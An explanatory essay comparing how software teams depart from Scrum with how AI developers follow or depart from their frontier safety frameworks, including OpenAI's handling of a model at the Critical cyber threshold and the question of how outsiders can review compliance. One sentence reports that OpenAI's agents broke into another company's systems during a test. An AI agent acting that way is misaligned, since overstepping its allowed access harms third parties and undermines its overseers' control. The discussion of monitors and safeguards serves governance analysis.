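# How AI developers depart from their published safety frameworks, compared with how software teams depart from Scrum

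## Scrum, "ScrumBut" and the safety frameworks of AI developers

Scrum is a method of organising software work in short, fixed-length periods. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland created it, and it was first presented publicly at a programming conference in 1995, according to *Reflecting on 30 Years of Scrum* (2025). Their rulebook, the *Scrum Guide*, defines a small set of roles, meetings and lists of work. Many teams that say they use Scrum change or leave out some of these. Practitioners call the result "ScrumBut", from the sentence "We use Scrum, but ...".

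A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will look for severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. AI developers, like Scrum teams, follow some parts of their policies more closely than others. Researchers have studied Scrum one element at a time, asking teams what they changed and why. Outsiders judging an AI developer can ask it the same questions about its framework.

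### One Sprint, from planning to retrospective

Suppose five developers are building an appointment system for a group of clinics. They work in two-week Sprints, Scrum's term for fixed periods of work. They should follow the rules that *What Do Practitioners Vary in Using Scrum?* (Diebold, Ostberg and colleagues, 2017) summarises from the 2013 edition of the Scrum Guide.

Scrum has three roles. The Product Owner talks to the clinics, finds out what they need and enters it in the Product Backlog, the list of everything the product still lacks. The Product Owner is one person, "not a committee", and nobody else may change the list or its order of priority. The Scrum Master keeps the team to the rules, organises the meetings and looks for changes that would make the team more productive. The Development Team has three to nine members, who organise their own work and between them have all the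 skills the product needs.

On the first morning, everyone meets for Sprint Planning. The Product Owner presents the items at the top of the Product Backlog, such as "a patient can cancel an appointment online", and the developers estimate how many they can finish in two weeks. Some teams estimate in person-hours, and others use story points, a relative unit in which an eight-point item should take about four times as much work as a two-point one. In planning poker, a common technique, each developer picks a number in private, they all show their numbers at once, and anyone far from the rest explains why. If the team has been finishing about twenty points per Sprint, it takes on about twenty. The selected items form the Sprint Backlog, the team's commitment for the two weeks.

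Every day after that, the developers hold a Daily Scrum of at most fifteen minutes. Each developer says what they got done yesterday towards the Sprint's aim, what they will do today, and whether anything is in their way.

At the end of the fortnight, the team holds the Sprint Review, where it shows working software to the clinics and takes their comments. An item passes only if it meets the Definition of Done, a standard that the team and its stakeholders share. For online cancellation, this standard might require that the code passes its automated tests, a second developer has read it, and the cancelled slot reappears as free in the clinic's calendar. In the Sprint Retrospective, the last meeting before the next Sprint, the team discusses how the work itself went and what to do differently.

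The Guide leaves a good deal open. Diebold and colleagues note that it places no explicit constraints on how a team assures quality. In an interview reproduced in *Ken Schwaber on Scrum* (Callanan, 2010), Schwaber said that the gaps are deliberate and that teams must fill them with good practice from elsewhere, giving risk management as an example. So a team departs from Scrum if it has no Definition of Done, but not if it never reviews its code, however unwise that may be.

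### "We use Scrum, but"

The word "ScrumBut" dates from 2006 at the latest, when Gunnerson (2006) used it as the title of a Microsoft blog post. One reader thanked him for the laugh, and another complained about people who ignore a basic tenet of Scrum and then say it didn't work.

Scrum.org, the training organisation that Schwaber founded, later formalised the joke in *What is ScrumBut?*, which divides a ScrumBut into three parts: the "but", a reason and a workaround. In one example, a team uses Scrum but finds a Daily Scrum every day too much overhead, so it holds one a week. In another, the team can't build a piece of functionality in a month, so its Sprints last six weeks.

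The six-week case shows why Scrum's creators object. If a team with a one-month limit cannot finish anything in a month, it fails visibly every month and somebody has to ask why. Perhaps the items are too large, or the testers sit in another department. A six-week Sprint hides the failure without fixing its cause. Schwaber made the general point in the interview that Scrum exposes what is wrong with an organisation, and that many organisations then change Scrum to fit the fault instead of repairing it.

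The Scrum Guide is therefore strict about partial adoption. Prechelt quotes its rule in *Non-standard agile processes*, a set of lecture slides from the Freie Universität Berlin: "While implementing only parts of Scrum is possible, the result is not Scrum." The trade site TheServerSide concludes that teams should avoid ScrumBut at all costs, and that a team practising it is lying to itself.

Not everyone who works with Scrum agrees. The Project Management Institute's *Re-thinking ScrumBut and ScrumAnd* argues that some teams cannot follow the rules economically, or at all, and that in some situations the rules are wrong. Prechelt tells his students that a changed process may be better or worse than the original, depending on how well the change suits the team. Even Jeffries, who defends Scrum, insists in *There’s a bit of a tempest going around …* that Scrum teams have a duty to keep changing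 how they work, within a small, fixed frame of roles and meetings that brings obstacles into view. The Guide can settle whether a team is doing Scrum, but determining whether a given departure did any harm takes separate evidence.

The 75% figure that circulates for how common ScrumBut is comes from a misquoted estimate by Schwaber. In an interview, he estimated that "75% of those organizations using Scrum will not succeed in getting the benefits" they wanted. That was a forecast about results, and he offered no survey to support it. Diebold and colleagues cite this interview but attribute to him the statement that "75% of companies that claim using Scrum, do not really use Scrum". Jeffries describes a critic of Scrum who turned the estimate into something "the Scrum community acknowledges".

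Better evidence supports the same conclusion as the misquotation, though. Diebold and colleagues cite a 2013 industry survey in which 55% reported using "pure" Scrum, but when they interviewed people at ten German companies about what their teams did, none of the companies conformed to the Guide. Ten companies are too few to estimate a percentage, but they suggest that a team's own label is weak evidence of its practice.

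### One rule of a safety framework

Frameworks differ in scope and detail, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists their common components: tests of what a model can do, capability thresholds, security against theft of the model, and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. The core is a set of if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

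OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because the company has applied it to a real model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

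In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tests its models in two stages. Before deployment, staff run automated evaluations, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They can follow these with "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside laboratories. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold based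 on both the test results and what it calls "holistic judgment".

Safeguards at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the Critical level they must also do so during development, and for cybersecurity the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership approves or rejects it. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and no one outside OpenAI's structure has a formal say.

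The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but continued testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, the company assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. These flaws had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it target a hardened browser, and it built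 an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse, monitors that can stop unauthorised actions, and limits on who may use its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged these safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

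The rule had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. But the rule does not account for the whole delay. A two-week pause in some training followed a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The case also shows how much the framework leaves to OpenAI's judgment. It gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI applied the instruction to halt by pausing the activities that fell short of the new controls. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, still described that update as future work.

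### Who has a framework

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its own. The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul. A few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

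By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Bengio and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Their list doesn't include several companies that made the Seoul commitments, such as Inflection, Mistral, TII and Zhipu, which signed at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later. The count is now a year old and was a minimum even then, so a company's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it has no framework today.

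The number of documents has also grown. OpenAI (2026) has added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with new rules in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anyone checking whether a developer followed its framework must now first establish which document, and which version of it, was in force at the time.

Scrum teams all use one Guide, which they cannot edit, whereas each AI developer writes its own standard and can revise it. The two kinds of document are still similar enough to compare part by part. Both name the people who make decisions and the people who oversee the rules. A Scrum team estimates effort before it commits to a Sprint, much as a developer estimates a model's abilities before it commits to a release. The Definition of Done corresponds to the finding that safeguards are sufficient, and the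 schedule of Sprints and meetings to the points at which a developer must test and report. Diebold and colleagues found that software teams mostly kept to the schedule but varied roles, estimates and quality assurance. Do AI developers vary the same elements, and for the same reasons?

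## Which parts of Scrum teams change, and why

Diebold and colleagues asked one person at each of ten German companies how their team handled each element of the Scrum Guide. The companies ranged from a start-up with four employees to a corporation with around 130,000, and nine of the ten worked on information systems. Each interviewee, a developer or development manager, described the most recent project on which they had used Scrum. The interviewers took notes instead of recording, and two of the researchers later reviewed the notes for part of the results to catch misreadings.

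Team size and the handling of requirements were about as stable as the schedule. However, a "variation" in this study can be either a broken rule or a choice that the Guide leaves to the team, so the ranking of roles, estimates and quality assurance as the most varied elements needs a closer look.

### Ten German teams, element by element

All ten companies worked in Sprints of fixed length and kept a Product Backlog. The smallest company picked a new Sprint length for each project, and another followed its four-week Sprints with two-week ones for clean-up work. The meetings followed the Scrum Guide less closely. Two teams held Daily Scrums of thirty minutes instead of fifteen, one of those two met only when it saw a need, and several teams used the time for discussion. Diebold and colleagues write that most of the companies did not follow the Guide on this point. Meetings still rank among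 the stable elements, presumably because every company held some form of planning and review, and only one never held a Retrospective.

Roles changed more. According to the study's table of results, only two of the ten teams had a Scrum Master without extra duties. In five others, the Scrum Master was also a developer, team leader or project lead, or had other extra tasks. The remaining three had no Scrum Master, counting one team that divided the role among three people. Five teams had a Product Owner. One of these Product Owners looked after the whole system as well as the team's part of it, and another was also a developer. The other three held the role as the Guide describes it. Only one team had both a Scrum Master and a Product Owner without extra duties.

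These counts depend on the choice of standard. *Real World Scrum* (Masood, Hoda and Blincoe, 2020) measured teams against both the Guide and the *Scrum Primer*, a handbook that gives advice on matters the Guide doesn't cover. The Primer lets a small team give the Scrum Master's job to one of its members. Diebold and colleagues found a five-person team at one company whose Scrum Master also programmed, which breaks no rule in the Primer.

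Teams can also estimate in different ways without departing from Scrum. Six of the ten teams used planning poker, and some companies counted in person-hours because they found story points too abstract. As Masood and colleagues point out, the Guide requires an estimate for every item in the Product Backlog but prescribes no technique, and the Primer accepts both points and hours. A team does depart from Scrum when someone else makes its estimates. Masood and colleagues found a technical lead who estimated for everyone, a Product Owner who asked one developer for a number, and an influential Product Owner who supplied the numbers personally.

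Most of the variation in quality assurance that Diebold and colleagues report breaks no rule, because the Scrum Guide doesn't prescribe testing techniques. All ten companies ran automated tests. Four mentioned code reviews and automated code analysis, and four mentioned manual tests.

Only one of the ten teams had a Definition of Done in Scrum's sense. Most of the others wrote acceptance criteria for each item, and several interviewees admitted that these were unclear. In teams without a Product Owner, the people who had built an item also decided whether it passed.

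### Beyond Germany

Two later studies asked similar questions in Pakistan and Poland. For *Investigating the Gap between Scrum Theory and Practice in Pakistan* (2020), Jilani and Ikram interviewed 22 people at five organisations. For *Exploring the Prevalence of Anti-patterns in the Application of Scrum*, Wróbel, Przała and Weichbroth asked 42 people in 2022 how often they had met each of 35 bad practices. Because the studies' questions differ, the rows below show whether the findings point the same way but cannot give a common rate.

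| Part of Scrum | Germany, 10 interviews (Diebold and colleagues) | Pakistan, 22 interviews (Jilani and Ikram) | Poland, 42 survey replies (Wróbel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | All 10 used a fixed length | 2 did not work in Sprints | 1 often saw the length vary |
| Scrum Master | 8 combined, split or lacked the role | 2 had none | No question on this |
| Product Owner | 5 had none | 10 had none | 6 often or always had one without authority |
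| Estimates | 6 used planning poker | In 8, the team did not make them | 13 often or always saw them imposed on the team |
| Definition of Done | 9 had none in Scrum's sense | 13 did not use one | 3 often or always saw disagreement over whether a task was complete |
| Retrospective | 1 held none, 1 held them rarely | 11 held none | 9 often or always went without |

Teams in all three countries generally kept Sprints, but not always the meetings within them. Half of the Pakistani interviewees had no Retrospective, eight had no Sprint Review and six had no Daily Scrum. In Poland, the Daily Scrum almost always took place every day, but 23 of the 42 respondents said it often or always ran past fifteen minutes. Teams seem to follow Scrum's schedule more closely than its rules for what happens at each event. *Agile Practices in Practice* (Diebold and Dahlem, 2014) reports a similar pattern in 24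 earlier studies covering 68 projects. Companies mostly adopted single practices instead of whole methods, and when they followed a practice only partly, they most often exceeded its time limit.

Few of the Pakistani teams lacked a Scrum Master, but 10 of the 22 interviewees said that theirs was also partly the Product Owner. In those teams, one person both set the priorities and kept the team to the rules.

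Masood and colleagues found, by contrast, that most of the teams they studied had a dedicated Product Owner and a dedicated Scrum Master. They interviewed 45 people from 30 companies and also observed five teams at work. Of the people interviewed, 29 were in New Zealand and most of the rest were in India and Pakistan. They sought volunteers through agile meetup groups and LinkedIn, which may have brought in people who take Scrum more seriously than average. The most common departure among their teams concerned the developers. Very few teams were cross-functional, and most had specialists with titles such as tester or business analyst.

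Small samples limit all these figures. If a quarter of all companies followed the Guide to the letter, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power), so the finding that none of ten conformed is compatible with a fair number of orthodox teams elsewhere. Diebold and colleagues also interviewed whoever was available and willing rather than sampling at random. They spoke to one person per company, and they warn that other teams at the same company may work differently.

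Larger surveys can miss how teams change Scrum practices. In one by Kurapati and colleagues, which Masood and colleagues cite, a third of 109 respondents complied fully with Scrum and nearly half complied strongly. But the survey recorded how many Scrum practices a team used, not how the team used them. A team with a half-hour Daily Scrum every second day could truthfully tick "Daily Scrum". Interviews reveal such changes and the reasons for them, so a few dozen good interviews are more useful than a large questionnaire for understanding why teams change Scrum. However, they are poor evidence of how common any one reason is.

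### Four kinds of reason

*Scrum in Practice*, a 2018 overview of 31 studies, lists seven motives for modifying Scrum and six general strategies for doing so. In *Why and how is Scrum being adapted in practice*, Hron and Obwegeser later went through 925 papers and identified nine objectives, including high performance and distributed development, and seven strategies. They also complain that studies of Scrum adaptation rarely build on one another. Four broader reasons are enough for judging a single departure. Teams change Scrum to save time or money, to fit their circumstances, because an older hierarchy is still in place, or because they have misunderstood the rule.

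Many teams probably lack a dedicated Scrum Master because their companies want to save working time. Diebold and colleagues infer from their interviews that the role isn't a full-time job for a single team, and that the companies without a dedicated Scrum Master didn't want to lose a developer's working hours to it. Two companies gave the role to one of the developers and were content, since a strong-minded, experienced person understood the technical side and had the others' respect. At another company, the developer who took it on only organised the meetings, so the team lost most of what the role is for.

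Teams also cut back on meetings. Mortada (2019), in *Deviations From Scrum Framework*, observed two teams in Sweden for about three weeks, interviewed six of their developers and surveyed people at other companies. In one team, each developer took an item after the planning meeting and divided it into tasks alone, which one of them said saved a great deal of time. As Mortada reads the Guide, the whole team should do this together so that everyone learns what the work involves. Ramirez Lahti, Tuovinen and colleagues, in *ScrumBut as an Indicator of Process Debt*, call such shortcuts process debt. The term is modelled on technical debt, in which a quick fix in the code creates more work later, and it applies when a team under pressure takes a shortcut in its procedure.

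Other teams face conditions that the Guide's picture of one team and one product leaves out. One of Mortada's teams depended on sixteen others, so its members kept leaving their own meetings to help someone else, and some items sat blocked for weeks. Remote work is another such condition. *A Delphi Study on the Adaptation of SCRUM Practices to Remote Work* (2025) reports preliminary findings from interviews with experts. Teams first tried to replace the shared office with frequent online meetings, which they found disruptive. Then they tried writing everything down, which took too long. They settled on short logs of decisions for absent colleagues and separate channels for different kinds of message. This is a convincing example of fitting Scrum to context, because the teams tried the obvious substitutes and can explain why they gave them up.

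A constraint can even determine whether a company uses Scrum at all. *Holistic B2X Mobile Application Development* (2026) quotes an interviewee whose company often chose between Scrum and Kanban, a method that needs no Sprints, based on whether anyone could serve as Product Owner. When no one could, the company did not call its method Scrum.

Nearly anyone can claim that a change to Scrum fits their context, which weakens this as an explanation. For example, a practitioner at a services company told Masood and colleagues that it was natural for the customer to act as Product Owner, because the company builds products for clients and has none of its own. Eloranta, Koskimies and Mikkonen (2016), in *Exploring ScrumBut*, count the same arrangement among their "anti-patterns", meaning practices that look convenient but tend to do harm. Chuniversiteit's *Exploring ScrumBut*, a written summary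 of that study, explains that such customers are often too busy to prepare the backlog, are hard to reach, and put their own side's interests first. Both accounts can be right, depending on the team. Checking whether a team's customer answers questions and keeps the backlog in order would show which one applies.

Some departures are left over from older ways of working. At one of the German companies, the Product Owner, the architect and the project leader, rather than the developers, chose the work for the coming Sprint. Diebold and colleagues call this a relic of the older, hierarchical process. Another company kept a separate team just to write specifications, although it also had a practical argument for this, since many other teams relied on its part of a very large project. Masood and colleagues saw project managers and business consultants deciding how much a team would deliver. Jilani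 and Ikram kept asking why until they reached what they took to be the root causes, bureaucratic management and a culture of specialists, which they consider the biggest barriers to doing Scrum properly. Eloranta and colleagues found more anti-patterns at larger companies than at smaller ones, and Chuniversiteit suggests that larger companies have more old practices to get rid of.

The last reason teams change Scrum is that they misunderstand it. Two of the five teams that Masood and colleagues observed set no goal for their Sprints, partly because they didn't see what a goal was for. Some teams skip the Retrospective for a similar reason, according to Chuniversiteit's summary. In Pakistan, only 32% of the Scrum Masters said they had received formal training, and Jilani and Ikram recommend more of it.

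Lack of training can't fully explain why teams change Scrum, though. Everyone Eloranta and colleagues interviewed had completed a certified Scrum Master course, yet the study found fourteen anti-patterns among their teams. Companies with more Scrum experience also tended to have more anti-patterns. This is consistent with what an interviewee said in *Holistic B2X Mobile Application Development*, that beginners stay close to the process while more experienced teams can make "meaningful deviations" that add value. Experience may teach a team which rules it can safely bend, or it may only make the team more comfortable bending them. Eloranta and colleagues did not measure how the deviations affected the product, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

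Interviews also record only the reasons people give, and members of one team may give different ones. In Mortada's second team, several people stayed silent during the Daily Scrum. The developers explained that people with nothing to share don't need to speak. Their Scrum Master blamed the members' cultural background, and was unhappy that he had tried and failed to change the habit. Mortada could not get a direct reason from anyone for three of the deviations. *Why do Software Teams Deviate from Scrum?* (Mortada, Ayas and Hebig, 2020), the paper that followed the thesis, traces 13 deviations at the two companies to the teams' doubts about the rules, the structure of the organisation and the complexity of the work.

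A few of the 13 deviations would not count in a study that compared teams only with the Scrum Guide. Mortada also compared them with practitioner handbooks, and so counted a planning meeting without an agenda as a deviation.

### Testing in the next Sprint

Eloranta and colleagues based their list on interviews with 18 teams at 11 companies in Finland. They recorded a practice as an anti-pattern if at least three teams had it and interviewees or the Scrum literature linked it to bad consequences. One of the fourteen anti-patterns is testing in the next Sprint. Scrum asks for a finished, usable product at the end of every Sprint, so a team must test what it builds within the same Sprint. Some teams delay testing because the testers belong to a separate department, the tests need manual work, or the company used to treat testing as a separate phase at the end of a project.

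Suppose the team building the appointment system for clinics completes twenty points of work in its first Sprint, eight of them for online cancellation. The testers are busy elsewhere, so nobody tests the cancellation feature before the Sprint ends. The team shows it at the Sprint Review anyway, where it seems to work, and counts all twenty points as done.

In the second Sprint, the team again takes on twenty points, because that appears to be its pace. The work includes a waiting list that offers each cancelled slot to the next patient, and the developers build it on top of the cancellation code. Halfway through, the testers report that a cancelled slot sometimes stays blocked in the clinic's calendar. The developers have to repair the cancellation code and then the waiting list, which relied on the faulty part. Nobody had planned time for this, so they finish perhaps twelve points, and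 the waiting list goes to the testers in the third Sprint.

The clinics were the first to suffer, although they did not know it. They had approved a feature after seeing a demonstration, and for two weeks everyone believed it was finished. The team also overcounted the points it had completed in the first Sprint. The real number was twelve, and the team would have planned less work for the second Sprint if it had known. Fixing the mistake later took more work than fixing it immediately would have, because by then other code depended on it.

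The practice is common, at least in Poland, where Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 42 people and 19 said that it happened often or always. More of them, 28, said that their teams often or always failed to finish everything they had planned for a Sprint, and none said that this never happened. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the two are connected and blame poor planning more than poor work.

How much harm follows is less certain. The clinic example follows the consequences that Chuniversiteit lists for this anti-pattern, which are wasted effort and bugs that are harder to fix. Eloranta and colleagues took these from interviews and literature and did not measure them. Heikkilä and colleagues, in a study described by Wróbel and colleagues, even concluded that letting items run on for several Sprints could not be classed as harmful. They studied about forty teams in one large organisation, where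 many items did so. People there blamed dependencies on other teams and the difficulty of splitting large items. An item that everyone knows is unfinished may do little damage, but untested work that passes for finished is worse because people make plans that rely on it.

### Whole Scrum or tailored Scrum

The Scrum Guide opposes leaving out any part of Scrum. In a passage quoted in Prechelt's lecture slides, it argues that each element has its own purpose and that omitting one "covers up problems and limits the benefits of Scrum". TheServerSide adds that a team that fails at something as basic as its method can hardly be confident about the rest of the project, but this argument is weak because it assumes that every change to the method is a failure. The Guide's argument deserves more attention because it explains how leaving out one part can do harm. It treats the parts as dependent on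 one another, so a team that removes one may unknowingly stop others from working.

Mortada described two teams in which one departure from Scrum seems to have led to others. Neither team had what he considered a real Product Owner, so nobody prepared the Product Backlog before planning. Without prepared items, the developers did not divide the work into small tasks, so they had no good way to tell during a Sprint whether they were on course. One team often missed its Sprint goal as a result, according to its agile coach, who said of such failures, "The team wasted 2 weeks for nothing."

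Mortada calls a deviation "inherited" when another deviation causes it. The team has no separate reason for it, so asking them to justify it or stop achieves little while the original deviation remains. These causal links rest on what a handful of people at two companies told him, and he assigned some of the causes himself. Still, they are a reason to look at a team's deviations together before deciding that each is minor.

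Defenders of tailoring can accept all of this without agreeing that every change sets off such a chain. Masood and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can follow Scrum without varying it, because the Guide leaves so much open. They suggest that this openness partly explains Scrum's success. Extreme Programming, a rival method with more detailed rules, was less open to tailoring, and in the surveys they cite its use fell from 23% of respondents in 2007 to 1% in 2019. Many other things could explain that decline, so the comparison is only suggestive.

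Practitioners often don't see their departures from Scrum as a problem. For *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), researchers showed practitioners a list of "process smells", warning signs that a team is using its task-tracking software badly. One was changing an item's acceptance criteria in the middle of a Sprint. All five people who commented on it said it wasn't a problem, because updating the criteria is better than keeping ones that everybody knows are wrong. Five of fifteen also denied that adding unplanned work to a Sprint was a problem, and one of them called it "normal operations".

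The answer about acceptance criteria is reasonable, but it covers two different kinds of update. A team may learn from the clinics that patients also need to cancel by phone, and raise the standard. A team may also find on the last day that the feature fails a test, and delete the test from the criteria. The respondents were also judging their own way of working.

Even the creators of Scrum do not entirely oppose changing it. Masood and colleagues report that Jeff Sutherland has dismissed deviations as "ScrumButts", but in 2025 he co-wrote an adaptation of the Guide, *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack* (Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland, 2025), which carries a notice that it changes the original. The older dispute over whether to blame the method or the team is also unsettled. *A study of Scrum @ S&P Global in the post-COVID-19 era* (Przybyłek, Belter and Conboy, 2025) has the subtitle "Unsuitable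 for remote work or just flawed implementation?"

Drægert and Petersen (2016), in *ScrumBut in Professional Software Development*, try to move past the question of whether ScrumBut is good or bad. They analysed 17 papers, interviewed nine practitioners at seven companies, and matched the reasons people gave for changing Scrum to four types of organisational culture. The same change can make sense in one company and not in another, depending on what each values. This helps explain why a company makes a change, but it is less useful for judging the change, since a company that values speed above all will find its own shortcuts sensible.

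Masood and colleagues offer a more practical test, which sorts variations into four classes. A *standard* variation is one that the Guide or the Primer explicitly allows, such as estimating in hours. A *necessary* variation fills a gap where the rules are vague, such as whether a team should estimate its items before or after dividing them into tasks. The other two classes contradict a rule. A *contextual* variation does so temporarily or rarely and for a good reason, usually with the intention of returning to the rule. A *clear deviation*, the only class that is ScrumBut in the bad sense, does so regularly, without a good reason and typically with no plan to stop.

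Under Scrum, developers should choose their own tasks. Masood and colleagues call a departure from this rule contextual if a team lead assigns tasks to a newcomer during the first weeks, or if a manager occasionally gives an urgent job to the most skilled person. They found a clear deviation in one team they observed, where the lead always assigned the work and made no effort to change this. Someone visiting for a single day might see the same thing in both cases. Telling the two apart requires knowing how long the practice has lasted, what reason the team gives, and whether it is doing anything to return to the rule. Masood and colleagues left many variations unclassified because they lacked this information.

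The test also relies on the judgment of whoever applies it, because the four classes don't measure whether a reason is good enough. Prechelt's comments on individual cases suggest that a reason is good only if it is true of the team in question. He thinks, for example, that a very mature team may manage without a Scrum Master after the last one has left, but that for most teams this is probably a big mistake. Someone can check whether a team is experienced enough to do this.

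One kind of change fits none of the classes. Some of the German teams relied on specialists and justified this by the unusual technical depth of the work and by greater efficiency. If the reason is sound and such a team means to keep its specialists permanently, its break with the rule on cross-functional teams is too lasting to be contextual and too well justified to be a clear deviation.

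## How to tell whether a developer follows its framework

Masood and colleagues could compare every team with the same Scrum Guide. Anyone judging an AI developer must first work out which framework and which version apply, since a company may have two frameworks and may revise either one.

### The text in force on the day

OpenAI's two frameworks overlap but set very different thresholds for serious harm. The Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 to cover its legal duties, applies to the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people could therefore count under the Frontier Governance Framework and be far below the Preparedness Framework's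 threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three areas.

Anthropic also has two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, exists to satisfy California's law, which can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects that the detailed promises are in the document with no legal force, while the binding one is vague. Gallagher is a critic of the companies and writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks their policies. Still, checking whether Anthropic broke the law requires a different document from checking whether it kept its word.

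A developer's conduct should be judged against the version of its framework in force at the time. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of versions on its website. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and three more versions followed by 26 May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A model released on 1 March 2026 therefore falls under version 3.0, and one released on 1 June under version 3.3. Version 3.4 may already be out of date, because an archive of company policies recorded a later date, 14 August, on Anthropic's policy page, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but its conduct before any revision should still be judged against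 the old text.

Whether a developer followed its framework can depend on which version was in force at the time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives xAI as an example of a company that didn't follow through, because it released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. But when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, xAI had published only a draft of its framework. The final version followed in August. Whether xAI broke a commitment or only departed from a plan depends on whether a published draft counts as a commitment.

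### Two standards, and what outsiders can check

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company does what its framework requires. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, would be enough to control the risks.

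A company can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review, most easily by promising very little. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its Frontier Compliance Framework because Anthropic designed that document to be easy to comply with. An adequacy review therefore needs a standard from outside the company, which can come from what other developers promise or from what older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power do.

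To check compliance, Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into "controls", specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their mock example, the aim is to keep a model's safety case (the argument and evidence that the model is acceptably safe) accurate after release. The controls include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls for each aim.

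OpenAI's rule for releasing a model at the High threshold requires staff to write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group to make a recommendation before release, and the company's leadership to approve it. A reviewer with access to the right files could check whether each of these happened. The rule also requires that the risks be "sufficiently minimized", which a reviewer can't check until OpenAI decides what would count as sufficient, for example by setting the share of dangerous requests that the model must refuse.

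Some provisions are worded so that a developer can't break them, which leaves nothing to check. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted any experts. Homewood and colleagues, who quote the line, recommend naming the conditions under which the company must consult someone.

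A reviewer also needs evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as public statements, organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from system logs, test results and the models themselves.

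Most outsiders have only the public part of the first tier and what they can learn by using a released model. They can check whether a system card appeared on the day of release, but not who inside the company had access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. For many commitments, the right verdict is therefore "cannot tell", which Homewood and colleagues also allow a professional reviewer to give.

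Anthropic and G42 have committed to paying outside reviewers, who would see more than the public does. Their reviews could still be unreliable, because the reviewers may want to keep a large client and employees may not tell them everything they know. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that outside checks of compliance were still limited.

### Four classes of departure

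Once the text and the evidence are in place, a departure falls into one of four classes:

- *Omission*: the framework lacks something that peers or established risk management include. For example, none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.
- *Breach*: the company's conduct falls short of its own framework. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
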